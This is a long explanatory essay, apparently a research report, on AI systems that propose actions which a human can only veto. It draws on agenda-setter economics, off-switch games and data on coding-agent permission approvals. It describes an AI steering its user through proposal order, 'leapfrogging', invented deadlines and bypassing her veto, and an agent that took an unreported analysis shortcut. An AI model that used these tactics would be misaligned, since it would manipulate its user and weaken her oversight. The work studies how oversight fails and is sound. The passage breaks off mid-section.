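Once the traveller has kept her promise and the pair holds B, the assistant still does better by stopping at B. Her veto doesn't help, because it lets her block changes but not force one. She could cancel the trip, but that would leave her with 0.

A package avoids the problem. So would a program that automatically exchanges B for A+ when the better room becomes available, provided the assistant can't switch the program off.

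Repeated dealings might also be enough. Suppose the traveller books one holiday after another, and each begins with A and offers the same route to A+. If the assistant ever stops at B, she refuses the city from then on. Let *δ* be the probability, after each holiday, that there will be another. An assistant that always keeps its promise expects 2 per holiday. One that breaks it gets 3 this time and 1 from every later holiday. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

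$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ \ge\ 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds if *δ* is at least one half. This assumes that the assistant cares about later holidays as much as the current one. An assistant whose training rewarded it separately for each booking would break its promise every time.

The traveller's promise raises a different problem, because she is promising to allow a swap of A for B that she would refuse under the myopic veto rule. If the contract binds her, she no longer has a veto over that swap. If she can still refuse when the time comes, the assistant has little reason to rely on her promise or to give anything in return.

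This matters more when the veto is there for safety. She would be giving up her power to block swaps that the assistant wants and she doesn't, which are the ones a veto is meant to stop. A designer may therefore want a veto that its holder cannot give up, even though the pair will then miss some gains. The pair's preferences would stay incomplete because the rules forbid the contract, however well the two could bargain. A narrower promise would be less risky. For example, she could waive her veto over the city only when the better coastal room is already on hold in her name.

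### The same dispute about markets

Wentworth came to these questions by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. In 2019 he answered that they have none, because a market's response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth. Soares objected that the traders would make contracts with each other. *Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

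Two traders are enough to illustrate the dispute. Alice and Bob get two offers:

- Alice gives up one pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms.
- Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first offer because she would only lose from it, and Bob vetoes the second for the same reason. If they accepted both, Alice would be two peppers ahead and Bob would be where he started. She could then give him a pepper, so that each gained one. Two traders with separate vetoes miss this gain, just as the travel pair misses its upgrade.

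Wentworth originally argued that real systems often have no channel for such side payments. For example, there is no bargaining between the pancreas and the thalamus over the body's energy supply. Soares replied that capable agents would work hard to create a channel, and that they might not need one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice gains a million dollars while Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. Before the toss, both do better by agreeing to accept the result. After it, whoever is due to lose a dollar could veto the trade. Soares expects sufficiently capable agents to keep the agreement, whereas standard economic theory predicts a veto unless something enforces the deal. The travel assistant at B faces the same choice as the trader who lost the toss. So whether a pair can merge without outside enforcement depends on whether its members keep an agreement that has turned out badly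 for them.

Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent, meaning a single maximizer whose choices would match those of the whole market. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if there isn't one, the traders are missing gains, and anyone who arranged the right contracts could take a share and get rich. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people.

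If people have looked for such profits for a long time and markets still lack a representative agent, these contracts must be hard to write, explain and enforce. An incentive to merge is then weak evidence that a merger will happen. A traveller and an assistant have an easier task than a market, because there are only two of them and one piece of software can hold them both to the terms. The market case still suggests checking which terms a particular product allows before assuming that its users and its AI will reach a single ranking.

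### When the two disagree about the facts

So far the traveller and the assistant have agreed about how likely each offer is. Wentworth and Lorell note that without this agreement there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. In the example, the terms depend on how many times more likely an offer of A+ is than an offer of B. Suppose the traveller thinks the two are equally likely, while the assistant thinks A+ is five times as likely as B. She gains only if the assistant's promise binds more than half as often as hers. The assistant gains only if its promise binds less than two fifths as often, so no contract of this kind satisfies both.

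If they swapped opinions, they could easily make a deal. The traveller would gain if the assistant's promise bound more than a tenth as often as hers, and the assistant would gain if its promise bound less than twice as often as hers. Each would in effect be betting on its own forecast. Bets and insurance may therefore make possible some deals that simple promises can't, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest.

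#### Two Bayesians with no compromise

Disagreement about facts also undermines Harsanyi's formula, which assumes shared probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, a reprint of work from 1989, consider combining two Bayesians into one. A Bayesian here has definite probabilities and a single utility function, and maximizes expected utility. If the two differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, every Bayesian ranking except their own two overrules some strict preference they share.

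Their numbers can be put into a travel setting. Suppose the traveller and the assistant both give a luxury suite a utility of 1 and no trip a utility of 0, with a hostel in between. The traveller gives rain a probability of 0.1 and the hostel a utility of 0.1. The assistant's figures are 0.3 and 0.4. They can choose between two plans:

- Plan X: if it rains they get the hostel, and if it stays dry they have a 5% chance of the suite and otherwise no trip.
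- Plan Y: if it rains they have a 50% chance of the suite and otherwise no trip, and if it stays dry there is no trip.

| | Chance of rain | Utility of hostel | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| Assistant | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.15 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Both prefer X. An agent with their average probability and their average utility prefers Y, so the obvious compromise goes against both of them.

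A different compromise doesn't help. To keep every shared strict preference, the pair has to value each plan at a weighted average of the values the members give it. Take equal weights. "The hostel if it rains" is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the traveller and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the assistant, which averages 0.065. The average chance of rain is 0.2, so a hostel in the rain must have a utility of 0.065 / 0.2 = 0.325. The same calculation for dry weather gives 0.185 / 0.8, or about 0.23. But a Bayesian with a single utility function needs one number for the hostel. With weight *w* on the traveller, the two numbers coincide only if

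$$w(1-w)(0.3-0.1)(0.4-0.1) = 0,$$

which requires *w* to be 0 or 1. If the members had the same beliefs or the same utilities, one of the other factors would be zero and any weight would do.

One could accept the two numbers and say that the pair likes hostels more when it rains. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) examines this approach. If the value of a prize may vary freely with the circumstances, many compromises become possible. But an agent's preferences then no longer reveal its probabilities and utilities, because a high value for hostels in the rain leads to the same preferences as a high probability of rain. Once the theory adds enough structure to separate probabilities from utilities, compromise is again impossible except under very restrictive conditions.

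This is a problem for the claim that bargaining ends in a single maximizer. Suppose the pair became a Bayesian with probabilities and a utility function different from those of both members. It would then refuse some change that both members wanted, as the averaged agent refuses X. They would have a reason to renegotiate, so the merger wouldn't be stable by Wentworth and Lorell's test. The stable Bayesian rankings are the traveller's and the assistant's, and adopting either makes that member a dictator.

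#### Agreeing for opposite reasons

It isn't obvious that a compromise should respect every shared preference. The traveller prefers X mainly because she thinks rain is unlikely. The assistant expects more rain but doesn't mind hostels. If she adopted its forecast but kept her own dislike of hostels, X would be worth 0.065 to her and Y 0.15, so she would switch to Y. They agree on X only because their disagreements about the chance of rain and how bad hostels are cancel out.

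Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity, and objects to treating agreement as binding when people agree for incompatible reasons. The tribute *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that war is good for them.

If Mongin is right, the two-Bayesians theorem is less of an obstacle, because a compromise may overrule spurious agreements. But a procedure based on consent doesn't reveal which agreements are spurious. The app's record that the assistant proposed X and the traveller accepted it looks the same whether or not they had the same reasons. To find out, someone would have to ask for their forecasts as well as their answers. Before accepting, the traveller could ask the assistant how likely it thinks rain is.

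#### Weights that follow the forecasts

Another response is to let the weight change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties with different utilities and beliefs who build or buy a machine to act for them both, such as a couple with a household robot. They choose the machine's policy before it starts. Critch proves that under a Pareto-optimal policy, the machine uses each party's own beliefs to evaluate how good an action is for that party, and over time gives more weight to whichever party's beliefs better predicted what it has observed.

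If the human starts with weight *w* and the pair then observes *o*, her new weight is

$$w' = \frac{w\,P_H(o)}{w\,P_H(o) + (1-w)\,P_{AI}(o)},$$

where *P*<sub>H</sub> and *P*<sub>AI</sub> are the probabilities that the human and the AI had given to that observation.

Critch and Russell explain the result with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each gets 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If their robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

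$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27.$$

No fixed weight achieves this. If the weight on Alice is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits every cake. Outside that range, it favours the same person whatever the cake's colour. At either boundary, it can either split a cake or favour one particular person, but the other person never expects more than 20.

The travel pair could make the same sort of bet. Suppose the pair can wait to see the weather before choosing between A+ and B, and that the traveller gives sunshine a probability of 0.75 while the assistant gives it 0.25. They start with equal weights, and sunshine raises the traveller's weight to 0.75, so the pair takes A+. Rain lowers it to 0.25, which is below one third, so the pair takes B. Neither member's utility depends on the weather. The traveller expects a utility of 2.5 by her own forecast, and the assistant expects 2.75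 by its own. Tossing a coin between A+ and B would give them expected utilities of only 2 and 2.5.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a simple agent of this kind to observe how it settles such bets. They also showed that the policy is equivalent to that of a single maximizer in an imaginary world where a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the first or the second party's beliefs and utilities are the true ones. The machine never sees the coin but learns from events how it probably landed, and each party's current weight is the probability that it landed that party's way.

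The hostel's two values come from the same process. The weights start equal, and rain raises the assistant's weight to 0.75 because the assistant had given rain three times the probability that the traveller had. The hostel is then worth 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325, as before. So a pair with different beliefs can act as a single maximizer, but its preferences between holidays change as evidence comes in. To predict its choices, an observer has to know both members' utilities, their forecasts, and how accurate those forecasts have been so far.

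Mongin's worry applies here too. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, at least one of Alice and Bob can expect no more than 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 from sharing. Both sign because each thinks the other will lose. The policy is Pareto-optimal only if we measure each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs.

The bet may favour the AI over the human. Suppose they start with equal weights, and each week the assistant assigns twice as much probability as the traveller does to what actually happens. After five weeks, her weight has fallen from one half to one thirty-third. She agreed to these terms because she trusted her own forecasts. If she thinks the assistant predicts better than she does, she should adopt its forecasts instead of betting against them. Once they hold the same beliefs, the weights stop changing and Harsanyi's formula applies again. Critch's result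 assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, which should be rare between a traveller and an assistant whose track record she can check.

The parties in these papers also hand over control once they have chosen the policy. Critch and Russell leave the case where the parties keep some control for future work, and they warn that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. A traveller who still has her veto can agree to take the city if it rains, then refuse it when it does. The assistant can likewise decline to propose A+ when the sun comes out. If each expects the other to back out, neither has a reason to accept the bet, and the pair can make only the choices that both approve at the time.

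## Who steers when the AI proposes and the human can only refuse?

The committee model treats the traveller and the assistant alike, because each can block any change. But only the assistant makes proposals. This gives it proposer power, the influence that comes from choosing what goes to a vote and in what order.

Suppose the assistant knows the traveller's ranking, can propose any option and expects her to follow the myopic veto rule. If *s* is the status quo, its best proposal is

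$$x^*(s) = \arg\max_x \; u_{AI}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_H(x) \ge u_H(s).$$

In other words, it picks its own favourite among the options she likes at least as well as what she has.

| Status quo | Changes the human accepts | AI's best move | Human ends with | AI ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | A, A+, B | propose B | 1 | 3 |
| A | A+ | propose A+ | 3 | 2 |
| A+ | none | nothing | 3 | 2 |
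| B | A, A+ | nothing | 1 | 3 |

The pair now looks like it is maximizing the assistant's utility under a constraint the human sets. Her ranking matters only because it divides the options into those she would accept and those she would refuse. Starting from O, she gets the city whether she values A+ at 3 or at 300. Each change she accepts tightens the constraint, so the assistant has to propose the city first. If she made the proposals and the assistant could only refuse, the pair would go from O to A+ instead.

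### The agenda-setter model

Political economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, the agenda setter, who proposes a public budget. If a majority of voters refuse it, a fallback budget takes effect. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

Suppose the deciding voter wants a school budget of $10 million and dislikes a budget more the further it is from that figure in either direction. If the fallback is *q* million dollars, with *q* below 10, she accepts any budget from *q* to 20 − *q* million.

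| Fallback budget ($ million) | Budget after the vote ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 (no larger budget can pass) |

When the fallback is below $10 million, lowering it leads to a larger budget. With no fallback budget, the official gets twice what the voter wants. If anyone could put a rival proposal on the ballot, the voter would get $10 million whatever the fallback was.

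Romer and Rosenthal apply the same reasoning to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend. They also warn that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from scratch, could raise spending on programmes that nobody wants closed.

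The traveller faces the same problem when she starts from O, and she can improve her position by arranging a better fallback. If she books the standard room at the coast herself before consulting the assistant, its best proposal is A+ instead of B.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model. State law gave each school district a fallback budget that grew by 6% a year from a base linked to its spending in 1916. Officials couldn't change it, and in many districts it was zero.

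*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studies 111 Oregon school districts that voted on their budgets in 1971, and its estimates support the agenda-setter model. Earlier work it summarizes found that the official's threat was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. Some districts did close their schools for several months after voters refused to pass a budget.

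The officials were far from all-knowing, however. Only 69 districts passed a budget on the first vote, while 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and 4 needed four. Ladha and colleagues also found no sign that officials learned about voters' preferences from losing a vote.

From 1987 to 1990, a change in the law gave each district a "safety net" of at least its previous year's spending if voters refused the proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to threaten voters with the fallback. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts because the fallback changed within the same districts. Other changes in those years could also have contributed to the effect.

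A proposer's power also seems to vary with the size of the district. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and finds that large districts used low fallbacks to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar pattern in 544 New York districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the middle voter wanted.

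### Proposers in the laboratory

Lupia (1994), in *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, assigned preferences to participants, whereas researchers in the field have to estimate what voters and officials want. Students at the California Institute of Technology took part in four groups, each with one randomly chosen setter. Policies were numbers from 0 to 999, and each student earned more the closer the outcome was to a number assigned to them. Each group went through 40 elections, and setters could decline to make a proposal.

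In the quarter of elections where voters could see the proposal, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, setters had to compromise. For each extra point between a setter's favourite number and the middle of the scale, the setter's proposal was about 0.8 points further from that favourite. Voters chose the better option for themselves 95% of the time.

In the other elections voters knew the status quo but couldn't see the proposal, so a setter had no immediate reason to compromise. Yet in the first three groups, setters proposed their own favourite in only 19 of 68 contested elections. Voters in these groups saw the result after each round, and the setters feared punishment in later rounds. In the fourth group Lupia withheld the results until the end, and the setter proposed its favourite in 13 of 14 contested elections. This suggests that the prospect of later refusals restrains a proposer, but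 the fourth group had only one setter, who also knew more about the voters' preferences.

Voters who couldn't see the proposal chose correctly 67% of the time. This rose to 85% when setters had to pay 20 units of the experiment's currency to make a proposal, but a fee of 10 made no difference. A setter will pay only for a big enough change, so voters could infer from the payment of 20 that the proposal was far from the status quo. A traveller who can't easily check a proposal might learn something in the same way if the assistant had to give something up to make one.

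### Why one veto protects better than a majority

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote. If proposals continue and each accepted one becomes the new status quo, a majority can end up with something that every voter likes less than the starting point. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies. The setter ranks them W, X, Y, Z, and the three voters rank them, from best to worst:

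- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

The status quo is Z. Of the three voters, two prefer Y to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer W to X. If the voters look only at the current vote, the setter can propose Y, X and W in turn and win every time. The group ends up with W, although all three voters prefer Z to W.

The paper proves that the setter still gets W even when voters look ahead, provided there are at least three rounds and the setter can adapt each proposal to the previous result. Voters pass Y in the first round because passing it leads to W, refusing it would eventually lead to X, and a majority prefers W to X.

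This works because the problem is "manipulable", meaning that from every policy except the setter's favourite, some change would benefit both the setter and a majority. When one human has a veto, the change must instead benefit both her and the AI. This condition fails whenever she and the AI have different favourites, since no change from her own favourite can benefit her. She can also keep the status quo by refusing every proposal. A company that replaces one reviewer's veto with a majority vote among three may therefore give an AI more control, even though more people check its proposals.

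### Refusing a good offer to get a better one

A veto protects the traveller from losing, but under the myopic veto rule it gets her only the city. If she looks ahead, she might refuse the city, hoping for A+, which the assistant also prefers to no trip. If refusal leads either to A+ or to no trip, refusing is better for her on average when the chance of A+ is above one third, because A+ is worth 3 to her and the city is worth 1.

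The assistant will offer A+ only if it believes she will refuse the city. Suppose both know that tonight's proposal is the last. Refusing would leave her with no trip, so she will accept the city. The night before, the assistant has no reason to offer A+, because it can wait. The same reasoning applies to every earlier night, so she gets the city however many nights there are.

Her threat can be credible if nobody knows which proposal will be the last. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 90% chance of another proposal. Two patterns of behaviour are then stable:

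- She always refuses the city, and the assistant offers A+ at once. If it offered the city instead, she would do better to refuse, because a 90% chance of A+ is worth 2.7 to her. The assistant would then expect only 1.8 instead of 2.
- The assistant always offers the city and she accepts, because refusing would bring at best the same offer later.

Which pattern holds depends on what the assistant and the traveller expect of each other. The assistant would also benefit from a deadline, real or invented. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues make this point about legislatures, where an agenda setter with no natural deadline gains by finding an excuse to impose one. Telling the traveller that an offer ends tonight could have the same effect.

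### When the assistant doesn't know what she wants

A refusal is also more credible if the assistant is unsure of her ranking, because she might really dislike the city. Suppose it is certain she would accept A+ but thinks there is a probability *p* that she would rather stay at home than go to the city. If it can make only one proposal, the city gives it an expected value of 3(1 − *p*) and A+ gives it 2, so it proposes A+ when *p* is above one third. An assistant that knows her tastes perfectly can therefore leave her worse off than one that is unsure.

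With repeated proposals, the person with the veto may also refuse offers she likes to appear harder to please. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that this can work. In one equilibrium, the proposer starts with high demands but gives way so quickly that she gets nearly her ideal outcome, unless that ideal is extreme.

They also find equilibria in which the proposer regains its power through a tactic they call leapfrogging. Suppose the only question is the length of the trip. The assistant prefers more days, up to its ideal of ten. The traveller's ideal is either four or six days, but the assistant doesn't know which. She dislikes each day too many as much as each day too few. She would accept up to eight days if her ideal is four, and up to twelve if it is six.

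Offering eight days is safe. Offering ten first doesn't help, because a six-day traveller would refuse and wait for the assistant to come down to eight. The assistant instead begins with slightly less than two days. A four-day traveller accepts, since the next offer will be ten days, which she likes less than no trip. A six-day traveller refuses, because ten days is no worse for her than two. Her refusal reveals her type, so the assistant can insist on ten days and she will accept.

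If delay costs almost nothing and *m* is the probability that her ideal is six days, leapfrogging gives the assistant about

$$2(1-m) + 10m = 2 + 8m$$

days on average. This is more than eight when *m* is above three quarters. The six-day traveller does worse than under the safe offer, because ten days is four days from her ideal and eight is only two.

### Menus and thresholds

A proposer that is unsure of the human's preferences may prefer to offer a menu. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, work out which menu is best for a proposer that can commit to one. If short trips are more likely than long ones to be the traveller's ideal, the assistant should let her choose any length up to ten days. She then often gets exactly what she wants. If long trips are more likely to be her ideal and the assistant cares only about the average length, it should offer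 ten days or nothing. The menu shrinks as her preferences become more likely to match the assistant's, because the assistant has less reason to expect a refusal.

If the assistant already knows her ranking, it has no reason to offer a menu with both the city and A+, since she would pick A+. She can demand a menu by threatening to refuse single offers, but that threat is no more credible than a threat to refuse the city. A designer can solve the problem by making the software show at least two trips, because any two trips in the travel table include at least one at the coast. But if the list were longer, the assistant could show the city next to something she likes even less.

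She could also commit to a threshold, for example by setting a filter that rejects any trip worth less than 2 to her. The assistant's best proposal from O is then A+. This has the same effect as a better status quo, except that she gets no trip if the coast is sold out. The filter works only if the assistant knows about it and she can't easily switch it off. Otherwise the assistant can wait until the last night, when she would rather remove the filter than stay at home.

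### When the AI wants what the human wants

So far the assistant has had its own ranking, and the veto has been an obstacle. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. The AI has one possible action, worth *u* to both of them. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

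Without consulting her, the AI can get the better of E[*u*] and 0. If it waits and she decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when *u* is positive, so the AI expects E[max(*u*, 0)]. The value of deferring to her is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(u,0)] - \max(E[u],\,0).$$

This can't be negative, because max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

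For example, suppose the assistant finds a mountain trip and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is worth 2 to the traveller and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If the assistant asks, she accepts only if she likes the trip, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The value of deferring is the difference, 0.9, which is the expected loss she prevents by refusing.

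Here the pair has one utility function, hers, and the veto gives the assistant information about it, so the assistant would keep the veto even if it could bypass it. The assistant in the travel table would not always keep the veto, because when the pair holds A+, it would get more utility if it could book the city without her consent.

A yes or no carries limited information, though. If a well-meaning assistant proposes the city and the traveller accepts, the assistant learns only that she prefers the city to no trip, and they may both miss A+. The off-switch game avoids this by allowing only one action. With several options, a well-meaning assistant has a reason to show her all the promising ones, as long as comparing them isn't too much trouble.

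An AI might also defer without being uncertain about the human's preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many steps, the AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned. So an assistant that asks permission doesn't necessarily share the traveller's goals.

### When the human makes mistakes

The AI's reason to defer weakens if the human sometimes answers wrongly. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer about the mountain trip with probability *e*, whether or not she would like it. Asking is then worth

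$$1.4(1-e) - 0.9e = 1.4 - 2.3e,$$

which is better than booking without asking if *e* is below about 39%. If the assistant were 95% sure that she would like the trip, it would ask only if *e* were below about 7%. The more confident the AI is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version in which the AI's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

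$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here *π*(*u*) is the probability that the human lets an action of value *u* go ahead, *π*′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules what the AI would have done alone. The first term is large when the AI is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on how good the action is. The second is what the AI would lose if she overruled it at random. The paper's example of a poor overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch.

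Designers can't simply make the AI as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, an AI that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli and colleagues study an AI that uses a person's stated preferences to learn what she wants. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the AI will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, rather than producing a single best estimate. The same condition applies when gaps in her preferences make her choices look irrational.

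*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot does worse if it is wrong about what they care about or how rational they are. The paper suggests that robots should use some judgement about orders but lean towards obedience.

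### When each knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may not have the information she needs to use her veto well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI helps someone delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the deletion code fits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two share these payoffs if the code runs:

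| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she refuses when she has version 1.0, because the average payoff is −1, and accepts when she has version 2.0, because it is 2. Overall they expect 1. They do better if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code:

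$$\frac{3 + (-1) + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

So an AI with exactly the human's goals can have a reason to bypass her veto. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and their expected utility would be 2.

In general, the AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues find that the AI can defer less often when the human is given more information, when the AI is given less, or when the two are allowed a limited amount of communication. More information or communication never lowers the payoff the two can expect, but a designer who wants to preserve the human's control can't assume that it will make the AI defer more often.

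The human may also trust a proposal that the AI knows is bad. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. The robot can go ahead or ask the operator, who can then let it continue or stop it. Its sensors show that the shelf will collapse, but the operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, values a safe retrieval at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, and so expects

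$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

She would let it continue even if it asked. Asking costs 100, so the robot doesn't bother, and the shelf collapses.

The failure disappears if the two agree beforehand that the robot will ask only when it has detected danger. The operator then treats the question as a warning and stops the robot. Tong calculates that this is worth 96 more on average than never asking, even after allowing for the robot's uncertainty about the operator's priorities. Without such an agreement, the operator may still learn what the question means over repeated rounds, either from what happens after the robot acts or from its willingness to ask despite the penalty for asking. In the second case her response comes a round late, because she doesn't yet know that the robot has asked when she decides whether she would step in.

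## How do people use a veto over machine recommendations in practice?

The traveller in the model reads every proposal and judges it by a fixed ranking, but real people may approve without reading or answer differently from one day to the next. Most current evidence comes from programming, where AI agents write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of these agents ask permission before they act, which gives the developer a veto like the traveller's.

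### How often people refuse

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rarely refuse its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of them, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

If nearly every request is harmless, a careful reader will approve nearly all of them, just as a traveller with nothing booked accepts every trip in the table. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are inattentive. Their response to a request they should refuse is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already seen 50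 or more requests.

Psychologists call the habit of following automated advice without enough checking "automation bias". The figures may overstate it, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the number of requests grew, since the stakes were low from the start. The figures also come from a product announcement in which Anthropic argues for replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

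Users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is like the package of swaps that the traveller could approve as a whole. There are fewer plans to read, and each describes where the work is heading. But a user may reject a plan only because she wants changes, not because she would rather keep the status quo.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, using session records. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do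 so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step.

Interrupting an agent differs from vetoing its proposal, because the agent may already have changed the status quo by the time the user steps in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons have little to do with conflicting goals. When the agent stopped by itself, it did so in 35% of cases to offer a choice between approaches, and such a menu can serve the user better than a single proposal.

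Anthropic found in 2026 that 62% of users had removed the veto for at least some actions, either by switching off permission checks at some point or by letting the software run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as deleting things or reading secret files. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote (61%) and the rest (67%).

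Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

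*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 interviews with a survey. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

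Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue. The same warning applies to anyone inferring the traveller's utilities from her record. If she approves whatever the assistant proposes, she will appear to share its ranking, with the city on top.

### A veto without information

Some people approve bad actions because the request gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

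In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe its actions and can control its behaviour. They did fieldwork in a biology laboratory where researchers were testing AI agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

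Reviewing the steps can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The traveller has a similar problem if the assistant's summary of a booking leaves out the cancellation terms, because she can refuse the booking but doesn't know she has a reason to.

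### A simulated day with a trip

The experiment closest to the travel example is in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the task and seven went beyond it.

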